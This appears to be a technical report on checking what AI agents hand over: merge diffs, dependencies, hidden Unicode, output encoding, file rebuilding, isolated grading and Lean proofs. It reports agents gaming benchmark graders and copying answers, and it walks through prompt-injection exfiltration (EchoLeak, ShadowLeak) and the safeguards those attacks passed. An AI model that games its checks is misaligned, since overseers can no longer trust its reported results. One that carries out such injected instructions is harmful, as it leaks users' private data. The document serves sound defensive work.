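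The receiving side should apply its rules to the change it is about to make, even if it has already checked the agent's patch. That change is diff(B, R), where B is the current version of the project and R is the version that would exist after the merge. In the June incident, the patch changed one file, but diff(B, R) included changes to 99.

A simple comparison can also detect this kind of accident when none of the files is protected:

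files(diff(B, R)) ⊆ files(P)

The symbol ⊆ means that every file on the left must also appear on the right. Merging a patch into a newer version may move its lines, but it shouldn't change files that the patch doesn't list. The comparison can't replace the other rules, because a patch that changes 99 files and lists them all would pass it.

Checking only the submission repeats the mistake in CouchDB, where the validator and the database read different copies of a repeated field. The mistake is worse if the agent's machine produces both the patch and the bundle, because a compromised process there could supply a harmless patch for the job to check and a different bundle for it to publish.

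The base branch can move again while a pull request waits for review, so the last check should happen at the merge, where GitHub can enforce it. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a rule that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files or folders before they can enter a protected branch. The rule applies to the pull request itself, so it works no matter which program created the change. A rule covering CODEOWNERS would have applied to the 99-file pull request even though the job's own protection had failed.

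OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a similar check in the company's tool for repairing security flaws. The tool writes a patch without changing the user's copy of the code. The user reads every changed source and test file and rejects unrelated cleanup or anything that weakens another security control. The tool then applies exactly that patch, and the user reviews the diff of the resulting files before running any tests. This second review would reveal a fault in the step that applies the patch.

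### What a valid diff can still contain

Even when the final change is exactly what the agent proposed, parts of it may do more than a reviewer expects. Build scripts, for example, run with whatever access the build machine has, and a harmful change to one may not affect the finished program's behavior or its test results. The team can confine the agent to source and test folders and require any change to the build to go in a separate pull request approved by a named team. Tests are programs too, so they should run in a fresh environment that holds no secrets.

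Dependency changes look small in a diff because the diff doesn't show the new package's code. One added line can bring in a package with thousands of lines, which may in turn require other packages. Lock files, which record the exact version of every package, are often so long that nobody reads them, and an altered entry can point to a different package from the one the readable dependency list suggests.

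A sensible rule is to have a person approve every new package or version, and then have the receiving side generate the lock file itself. GitHub's setting for excluded files helps by removing lock files from the patch. Excluded files also skip the protected-file and allowlist checks, so the team should confirm that they are absent from the final pull request. The right fix for some bugs is a newer version of a package, which the agent can't add on its own under this rule. It can still name that version in its explanation and leave the change to a maintainer.

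A submodule, which is a reference to a particular commit in another repository, can also bring in outside code without making it obvious to a reviewer. Its diff shows only one commit identifier replacing another, even if the new commit contains an entirely different library. GitHub's signing interface can't represent submodule changes, so the service detects them and uses an ordinary push instead. The push delivers the change but doesn't show whether the new commit is safe. The team should treat the change as a new dependency and read the code at the new commit.

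Binary files are even harder to review, because a normal diff shows only that they have changed. Code can hide in a file that looks like test data, as it did in the xz backdoor of 2024. The simplest rule is to refuse binary files from the agent. If a test needs an image or a compressed archive, the agent can supply a short, readable script that creates it, and the receiving side can run the script in a fresh environment. If no script can produce the file, as with a photograph, a maintainer can get it from a source the agent doesn't control.

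Generated code is readable, but few people read it. A program may produce hundreds of files from a short description of an interface, and a hand-made change among them is easy to miss. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that regularly regenerates about 250 files and therefore needs a higher file limit. Raising the limit lets the workflow run, but it also makes an unwanted change harder to notice.

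It is better for the agent to hand over only the source of any generated files. The receiving side then runs a trusted version of the generator and uses its output. If the project has to store generated files, an automated check can regenerate them and reject any difference. GitHub has a setting that leaves its compiled workflow files out of the agent's change and reminds the maintainers to recompile them.

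GitHub's own development provides a mild example of the problem. The pull request that introduced "request-review" changed six files, including a regenerated workflow file. An automated reviewer noticed that this file contained substantial changes unrelated to the pull request's feature, including an error in the workflow's schedule. GitHub's diff view also collapses files that the repository's .gitattributes file marks as generated, so a team should protect .gitattributes as well.

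### Code that looks different from what runs

A reviewer can read every line of a diff and still see something different from what the compiler processes, as *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) demonstrated. Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, which are needed because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often appear next to English words or numbers. An editor follows these characters when it displays the text, but a compiler processes the text in the order the file stores it.

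Many programming languages accepted direction characters inside comments and quoted strings. Boucher and Anderson showed that these characters could make an active line look like part of a comment, or a comment look like active code. In the bug-fix example, a maintainer might see a password check that the compiler ignores because it is really inside a comment. The technique worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. Boucher and Anderson also described a related trick that uses look-alike letters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", to make two different functions appear to have the same name.

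Boucher and Anderson recommended that compilers reject or warn about direction characters that remain in effect at the end of a comment or string, and that editors and code hosts make such characters visible. In late 2021, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain direction characters, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code began marking them in the editor. Rust 1.56.1 made direction characters in comments and strings an error by default. Version 12 of GCC, a widely used C and C++ compiler, added a warning. In 2025, GitHub extended its warnings to other hidden characters.

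Go's developers left their compiler unchanged. Russ Cox, who led the project at the time, argued that the deception happens when people read code, so editors and review tools are the right place to deal with it. His point is fair, since a compiler check covers only one language and misses configuration files and scripts. But a warning in a review tool protects only people who use that tool and heed the warning.

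The receiving side can avoid this dispute by checking the final diff with a short program before anybody reviews it. The program would reject characters that change text direction and other invisible characters in source code, scripts and configuration, as well as names that mix letters from different alphabets. It has to check the stored characters because a screenshot or printed page shows only the misleading version. A reviewing model that receives the text in its stored order may be harder to fool this way than a person, but the program gives a definite result and needs almost no compute.

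A program with an Arabic or Hebrew interface may need these characters in its translations, so banning them from the whole repository would reject legitimate work. The team can keep translated text in separate data files and permit the characters only there. If a test needs one in source code, the programmer can write its numeric code instead, which produces the same character when the program runs and stays visible in the diff.

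## Rewriting text and files before people or programs open them

Agents also hand over text that never reaches a compiler, such as a reply to a bug reporter, a database entry or a monthly report. The program that opens this text may treat part of it as an instruction. To prevent this, the receiving side can sanitize the text first by removing or neutralizing anything that could do harm.

### Why the place of use matters

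Programs reserve certain characters for their own instructions, so the same string can be harmless in one program and active in another.

| Where the text goes | What the program reacts to | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A "less than" sign can start a formatting tag. | `<b>` makes the text after it bold. |
| Database query | An apostrophe can end a text value. | The name O'Brien makes a query fail. |
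| Command line | A semicolon separates two commands. | Adding `; date` to a command also prints the date. |
| Terminal | An invisible escape character can start a display command. | The text after it turns red. |
| Spreadsheet | An equals sign at the start of a cell marks a formula. | `=1+1` appears as 2. |

A spreadsheet treats `=1+1` as a formula and a web page treats `<b>` as formatting, but each shows the other's string unchanged. A filter therefore can't determine whether a string is safe without information about where it will go. Terminals are easy to overlook because people often print log files there. Display commands in a log can clear the screen or overwrite earlier lines, so a maintainer reading the agent's log might miss a warning.

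Encoding for the place of use replaces the reserved characters with substitutes that the program displays as ordinary text. Suppose the agent writes "The parser fails on <b> tags." A browser would hide the tag and show the word "tags" in bold. The web page's code can prevent this by encoding the sentence before inserting it:

```
The parser fails on &lt;b&gt; tags.
```

Encoding an agent's output for a web page replaces characters such as `<` with codes such as `&lt;`, so the browser displays a tag as the agent wrote it. It is best to store the original text and encode it only when a program is about to use it. If the team encodes it on arrival, a terminal will show the codes instead of the tag, and so will a web page that encodes the text a second time. Encoding for a web page also leaves `=1+1` unchanged, so a spreadsheet would still calculate it.

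For databases, a parameterized query keeps the text out of the command altogether:

```
db.execute("SELECT id FROM reports WHERE reporter = ?", ["O'Brien"])
```

The question mark holds a place for the name, so the apostrophe has no special effect. A program can similarly protect a command line by passing each argument separately instead of assembling one line of text. The semicolon then loses its special meaning, but the command still interprets its own arguments, which is how Codex's list of safe commands failed.

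### OWASP's guidance on output handling

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, covers these problems in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in its list of ten risks for applications built on language models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a web security survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), still uses the 2025 list and matches this entry to two much older classes of software flaw: failing to encode output properly and loading untrusted serialized data, a stored form of a program's objects. *Handling Untrusted Data*, a guide for users of the Qt application toolkit, counts generated data as untrusted and warns that loading serialized data can run malicious code.

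OWASP describes five typical failures. An application might run the model's output as a command, let a browser run a script in it, or execute a database query that the model wrote. It might also build a file path from the output, which could lead outside the intended folder, or paste the output into an email without encoding it.

OWASP's main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends. It recommends encoding the model's output to suit the place where it will be used, and using parameterized queries for any database operation that involves it. It also recommends a strict content security policy, which lists where a browser may load a web page's images, scripts and other material from. Logging can help a team notice unusual output that the other measures missed.

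Parameterized queries stop an unexpected value from changing a query that a developer has written. They don't help if the model writes the whole query, as in OWASP's example of a user who asks a chatbot to delete every table in a database. The application needs to run such queries through a read-only account, or let the model choose among queries that developers have written. For commands, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to execute a model's output automatically.

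### How links and images carry data out

A web address can carry data as well as name a destination. If a browser requests `https://example.com/page?note=hello`, the server at example.com receives the word "hello" and can record it. A prompt injection can make a model put private data into an address on the attacker's server.

Data placed in a web address leaks when somebody's computer requests that address. A link normally requires a click, but a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer (Microsoft, 2025). A document that loads images from the internet can leak data in the same way when somebody opens it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) reports that this type of leak had appeared in about a dozen products by June 2025. He expects it wherever a system combines private data, text from attackers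 and a way to send data out.

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public information in *EchoLeak*. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could put private data into an image address, and the employee's application would request the image without the employee clicking anything.

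Three safeguards failed. A prompt-injection classifier missed the instructions because they resembled an ordinary business request. A filter removed links written in one form of Markdown, a notation for formatting text, but missed an equivalent form. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch addresses elsewhere on request, which made the service a confused deputy like OpenAI's package proxy.

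Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the missed form of link from incoming external content. It also reportedly gave customers ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

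A more dependable link filter would parse the Markdown into headings, paragraphs, links and images before applying its rules. Both forms of link would look the same after parsing. The filter could then write new Markdown from the parts it permits, much as GitHub's sample code writes a fresh copy of each request.

### What link and image rules prevent

An application can block these leaks even if it fails to recognize the prompt injection.

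| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show no external images | Leaks that happen as soon as an answer appears | Links that a user clicks |
| Allow links only to listed sites | Direct requests to an attacker's unlisted site | Requests that a listed site forwards elsewhere |
| Remove the part of a permitted link after the question mark | Data hidden in that part | Data elsewhere in the address |
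| Load images only from addresses the application has signed | Requests for image addresses that the model invented | Ordinary links |

Microsoft prefers deterministic measures such as these, which give the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked that route and later extended the approach to some untrusted links. Google's Gemini doesn't display external images, according to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx.

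Reddy and Gujral rate link allowlists and strict content security policies as effective against EchoLeak's automatic leak, but they ran no experiments. That rating holds only if the allowlist excludes services that can forward requests, since EchoLeak worked even though Microsoft's policy already excluded unknown sites. In 2026, Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that could put private data into outgoing requests after a user clicked a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image service, which suggests that the data again passed through a trusted Microsoft service. ThaiCERT knew of no active attacks.

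Rules for displaying answers also don't cover requests the agent makes itself. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser could not block it. The agent's network access needs a separate allowlist.

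The bug-fixing team could remove images from the agent's replies and allow links only to the project's repository and documentation. This would sometimes remove a useful link, such as one to a bug report for another project's library. The reply could show that address as plain text for the reader to copy, as long as the website doesn't turn it back into a link.

### Transform, verify and rebuild

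Files are harder to sanitize than chat messages because a format such as PDF can hold scripts, links and other files in many places. Defence and intelligence agencies have long had to move files from less trusted networks to more trusted ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this in "Pattern: Safely Importing Data", which the news archive Cybertzar (2018) dates to July 2018. The NCSC describes the problem as importing information from an untrusted source "without accidentally importing malware".

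Tutin (2023), in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, calls the pattern's philosophy "transform and verify". Combined with a final rebuilding step, it works like this:

1. Software on the untrusted side opens the complex file and converts its content to a simple format.
2. A separate verifier checks that the simple version follows every rule of that format.
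3. Software on the trusted side builds a new file from the verified content. The original file never crosses the boundary.

The first step is the most dangerous, because programs that read PDFs are complicated and a malicious file may exploit a flaw in one. The design therefore keeps that program off the trusted network. An attacker who takes it over can send only data that passes the verifier, which should be too simple to compromise the program that builds the new file. However, the attacker could replace every sentence in the document, since false text can be as well formed as true text.

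High-security systems can run the verifier on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. A software verifier is cheaper but may have flaws of its own. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake* (Bratus), a document from the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends generating the checking code automatically from a machine-readable model of the format. Programmers then don't have to remember every rule, and two programs that use the same generated code are less likely to interpret the same file differently, the way CouchDB's two parsers did.

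The verifier also has to decode encoded data and check the result. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with partner agencies for operators of industrial equipment, gives the example of a base64 field. Base64 can represent any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so checking the field's length and characters reveals little about its content. The NCSC also warns that a one-way network connection is not enough if software on the trusted side then has to make a raw file safe. The hardware should check the file's structure before that software reads it.

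The NCSC published guidance on moving data between networks in May 2026. It no longer recommends its previous security principles for new architectures, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is also phasing out the original import pattern and will replace it. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) stresses that organizations should examine the whole flow of data instead of relying on one appliance between two networks. According to Digital Watch, the guidance still describes a series of steps that build confidence in the data, so transformation and verification may well appear in the replacement patterns.

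### Rebuilding compared with scanning

A scanner looks for signs of harmful content and normally leaves the file unchanged if it finds none. The Australian Signals Directorate's security manual for government systems (2025) requires staff who import data manually to scan it for malicious and active content and quarantine anything that fails. Scanning preserves good files and alerts the organization to attacks, but it can miss an attack the scanner's makers haven't anticipated and let the harmful file through intact.

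Companies sell the rebuilding approach as content disarm and reconstruction. It treats every file the same way, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack to remove it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor brochure, says the product's extraction and building software does not detect malicious content "by design". The software records files that it can't extract or build as expected, which may indicate an attack, but it can remove other attacks without anyone learning of them. An organization that wants to know who is attacking it can also run a scanner.

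Everfox also claims that its method leaves content completely free of malicious material, which is too strong because the result depends on what the builder copies. If the simple format includes links, for example, a harmful link can pass into the new file. Rebuilding also damages some legitimate files by invalidating digital signatures, and it may remove forms or calculations that people need.

### A PDF report from a model

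Suppose the maintainers ask the agent for a monthly PDF report with a summary of the bugs, a chart and a few links. Everfox describes increasingly strong defenses for a company that accepts PDFs from customers, and most of its reasoning applies here.

Checking that the file's name ends in .pdf doesn't establish what the file contains. Opening it in a PDF reader would confirm the format, but a valid PDF can still contain scripts. A scan for scripts could miss those in unexpected parts of the PDF, and the file might exploit a flaw in the scanner.

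With the rebuilding approach, a disposable machine opens the PDF, extracts the content and discards the file. It writes the text as a list of headings and paragraphs and the chart as a grid of colored pixels. The verifier rejects any other type of content and checks that the sizes are consistent. For example, a chart 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with three bytes per pixel, must contain exactly 1,440,000 bytes. A second machine then makes a new PDF using the team's own template.

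| In the agent's PDF | In the rebuilt PDF |
|---|---|
| A paragraph | The same words in the template's font |
| A chart | A new image with the same pixels |
| A script | Nothing, because the simple format has no place for scripts |
| A link | The address as plain text, or a link if the site is on the team's list |
| An attached file | Nothing, unless the team puts the attachment through the same process |
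| White text on a white background | Visible black text |

The last row is useful because Microsoft lists white text as a common way to hide instructions for a model. A maintainer can now see the text and ask why it was there. But a model that reads the new PDF will still receive the instructions.

The team controls how the agent delivers its work, so it can avoid the most dangerous step, which is opening a complex file from the agent. A government network has to accept PDFs because the people sending it files use them, but the team can ask the agent for headings, paragraphs and a table of numbers in a simple format. The receiving side can verify those, then draw the chart and create the PDF itself.

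### Invisible characters and plain falsehoods

Microsoft notes that attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary prose by using invisible Unicode characters. A maintainer might approve a summary that looks harmless, while the next model reads the hidden text as well.

A strict ban on invisible characters suits source code but is too broad for prose, which sometimes needs them. Persian uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji use another to combine several symbols into one. The team can remove most invisible characters and permit these two only where the language or emoji requires them. It should flag any message that contained a long run of invisible characters, because removing them silently would also remove evidence of an attack.

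Unicode normalization, which converts different versions of a character to a standard one, can also simplify odd text, but its more aggressive forms can change the meaning, for example by turning "10²" into "102". Normalization doesn't make the Latin and Cyrillic "a" identical, so names and web addresses still need a check for look-alike letters. The sanitizer should also check its final output, because deleting one forbidden string can join the text on either side into another.

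Microsoft points out that even a plain text file with no unusual characters can contain a prompt injection. It can also contain a false statement. If the agent writes that a vulnerability affects only old versions when it affects all of them, every step described here will preserve the error. OWASP treats improper output handling as separate from overreliance, which concerns whether a model's output is accurate and appropriate. Rebuilding the report in the team's own template may even make the false statement more convincing. A label saying that a model wrote the report would at least warn readers that nobody has checked its claims.

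## Checking that the output is correct and safe to use

Rebuilding a report removes any scripts but keeps any false statements, and a patch can apply cleanly without fixing the bug. The receiving side has to check for these problems separately. It can use several kinds of check, which establish quite different things.

### What a pass shows

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
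| Recomputing the answer | The answer is right for the question the checker computed. | Whether that was the right question |
| Type checking | The program combines values only in permitted ways. In some languages, it also can't reach files or networks it has no permission for. | Whether the code does the right thing with what it can reach |
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried. | Every other input |
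| Static analysis | A tool that reads code without running it found none of the patterns it looks for. | Other kinds of flaw, and cases the tool missed |
| Formal proof | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers. | Whether people need that property or a different one |
| Review by a model | The model raised no objection. | How often it misses a flaw, and whether the text swayed it |
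| Review by a person | Somebody who knows the project's purpose raised no objection. | How carefully that person read, and what they overlooked |

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an agent claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a single multiplication shows whether the claim is true, however the agent found the factors. A program can also count the bugs in the tracker and compare its own total with the one in the agent's monthly report.

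Ordinary type checking rejects a program that adds a number to a date, but it accepts a login function that always returns "true", because "true" is a permitted value.

Tests are good at finding common errors and bad at finding rare ones. If a flaw affects a fraction f of inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A run of 1,000 random tests will miss a flaw that affects one input in 1,000 about 37 percent of the time. If the flaw appears only for one particular password, practically any number of random tests would miss it, so someone has to find it by reading the code or prove that it isn't there.

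Static analysis can find a flaw that matches a known pattern, such as a password written into the code. It is less useful for finding mistakes that depend on the program's purpose, such as shop software that refunds customers more than they paid.

### Keeping the grader out of the model's reach

A test result is worth little if the code under test can change it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in benchmarks for coding agents, where a grading program runs the agent's work and awards a score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) from the University of California, Berkeley, used an auditing agent to examine ten popular benchmarks. The agent mapped each benchmark's trust boundaries, looked for eight classes of flaw, and confirmed its findings with a working demonstration.

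The demonstrations achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks, and the audit found 219 distinct flaws. On six benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and the grader shared an environment, or that the grader accepted results from a place the agent's code could influence. The audit shows how easily someone could inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how many published scores are inflated. The paper does cite a real case, in which a coding model copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' own history.

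Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs almost always stopped the original demonstration, but in a new audit only four benchmarks, which already had good isolation and fixed scoring rules, had improved by more than half. Three rounds of auditing and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10 percent on all four and to zero on two. The others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, need a new design because a patch can't separate a grader from an agent that shares its environment.

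Moving the tests to a fresh machine solves only part of the problem, because the tests have to run the agent's code there. That code can interfere with the test program and report a pass. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies out the files it changed, within limits on their location and size.
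2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original project and runs the agent's code there on the test inputs. This second environment has no network access and doesn't contain the expected answers.
3. A trusted program outside both environments, called the Oracle, receives the outputs in a strict format, compares them with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

One task asks the agent to add a feature to a small programming language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` produces `"ace"`. The second environment receives only the expression. If the agent's code takes over that environment and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect, because the Oracle checks for the string `"ace"`.

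Houlamy and colleagues had agents convert 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new graders agreed with the original ones on 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve others, the agent had altered or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

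In a harder test, an attacking model tried to pass every task without solving it. It had access to the grading code in half the attempts. Of the 307 attempts it completed, 64 passed. Forty-seven passed because the original tests were too weak, twelve reused answers that were already public, three produced the right outputs without the required code, and two exploited mistakes in the conversion. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had tests that an agent could pass without solving the task. One task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset, but its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. According to R&D World, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems it audited.

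The design can't grade a task whose result is a running service or a speed target. Most of the converted tasks from one benchmark still rely on the original test program's report on whether old features work, because converting thousands of those tests would have been impractical.

The team in the bug-fix example can copy the main idea fairly easily because its product is a command-line tool. A trusted program can send inputs to the modified tool in a sandbox, collect what it prints, and compare that with expected outputs stored elsewhere. The team should run its own version of the existing tests, not any version the agent has edited. New tests from the agent are still useful to a maintainer, but passing them shows only that the agent's code agrees with the agent's tests.

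### Type checking what an agent's code can reach

A type checker can examine code before it runs, so the code can't interfere with the check. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to limit what an agent can do. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala, a general-purpose language, instead of calling tools directly. TACIT runs only the programs that pass the type checker.

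TACIT is based on capabilities, the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed to solve the confused deputy problem. A program needs one capability to write to a certain file and another to contact a certain server. An experimental feature of Scala 3 adds a list to every value's type, showing which capabilities the value could use. If the list is empty, the code is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file, contact a server or affect anything else outside itself.

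Secret data arrives in a wrapper called Classified. The agent's program can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's "map" method:

```
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
key.map(text => { log.write(text); text })    // rejected
```

The second line computes the length of the secret, and the result is also Classified. The third line tries to copy the secret to a log. The function needs the capability for the log file, so its list of capabilities isn't empty and the compiler rejects the program. If the program prints a Classified value, the agent sees asterisks while the user's terminal shows the contents. When the agent needs a summary of a secret document, a separate trusted model writes one, which stays in the wrapper.

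The type checker also limits how long a capability lasts. A program can request access to a folder for one block of code, but it can't return anything that would let it use the folder later. The compiler forbids features that would hide a capability from the checker, such as forcing a value into a different type.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority. Two models each ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper.

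| Model | Trials with a leak, wrapper on | Trials with a leak, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

Most of the difference came from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in eight of them and Sonnet in two. Sonnet resisted every prompt injection even without the wrapper, so those trials couldn't show whether the wrapper helped it.

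Even if the 131 trials were independent, finding zero leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and these trials reused the same few tasks and attacks. The type rules are a better reason for confidence because they apply to every program the agent could write, provided that the compiler and the roughly 1,000-line supporting library are correct. When the AgentDojo benchmark was adapted to run on TACIT, TACIT blocked every injection except one.

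The restriction had little effect on performance. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. They had to rewrite at most about 8 percent of their programs after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it.

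TACIT doesn't check whether the agent's answer is correct or cover leaks through timing, such as a program that runs longer when a secret contains a certain word. If the agent may start other programs, the guarantee depends on the list of permitted commands. This matters for a coding agent, which usually has to run a project's tests. The type checker examines the Scala programs through which the agent acts, but not the patch it hands over. An agent could therefore use only permitted file operations to write a back door into a Python project, and all its Scala programs would pass.

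### Fixing the theorem before accepting the proof

A formal proof can cover the patch itself, if someone can state what the code should do. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a relatively small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof, however long or strange, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

The kernel establishes only that the proof fits the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

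aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. For example, a statement that applies only to numbers above 3 and below 2 is true because there are no such numbers, so a valid proof of it establishes nothing useful.

This kind of mismatch is common enough to look for. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the mathematics papers it released in October 2026, and Xena found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's stated main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that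 the code covered the main theorem.

The receiving side can prevent the mismatch by writing the statement itself. Lean's comparator tool is built for this. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, anyone dealing with a possibly malicious proof should use it, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in that category. The procedure has four steps:

1. In a trusted environment, somebody writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder where the proof should go.
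2. The same person lists the axioms the proof may use. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits the three standard ones.
3. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands during a build, and exports it in a simple format.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the submitted statement matches the challenge, including every definition it depends on. It also checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts every step.

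The match has to include definitions because a model could leave the theorem's wording alone and redefine one of its terms. The list of axioms matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed how a false proof can pass when someone overlooks an extra axiom. Lean's logic and its compiler gave different results for one text-handling function, so a proof that was allowed to rely on the compiler could derive a contradiction and, from that, prove anything. The Lean team fixed the flaw within five days. Even before the fix, a receiving side that permitted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the false proof, because it needed an extra one.

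Fixing the statement can be the hardest part. The classification of finite simple groups now has a machine-checked proof, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those for the sporadic groups. Software raises a similar problem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that, for any input smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level,

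decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This rules out any loss of data in that round trip. But a program that returned its input unchanged both times would also satisfy the equation. The equation doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files, or that damaged files are safe to open. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, and tests can check some of what the theorem leaves out.

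Proofs about ordinary software are getting easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub agent that wrote the specifications and proofs for three real codebases, producing over 1,200 theorems and finding bugs in a drone autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, but an agent that chooses its own theorems can leave out properties that it can't prove or that would expose something it is hiding. A team that relies on the proofs for safety should choose at least the most important theorems itself.

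A Lean proof also doesn't certify the prose that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean version still proves the formal theorem. But a model translating an argument into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step, so a reader relying on the written argument has to check it separately.

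### When the proof checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a second checker that another developer had written independently in Rust. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof depended on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression, and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the faulty expression placed there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, and nanoda's bug was already fixed in its current version.

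In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the case as evidence against second checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a specialized AI to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the AI found. This answers much of Paulson's objection, although these bugs were found through a deliberate search rather than in false proofs that someone had submitted in earnest.

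A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part from the official code. Nanoda was a better second check because its author had written it separately. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two further checkers, chosen with shared bugs in mind, that Lean began to include in October. The first, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, so the remaining risk lies mostly in the compiler and supporting software it relies on. The second, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

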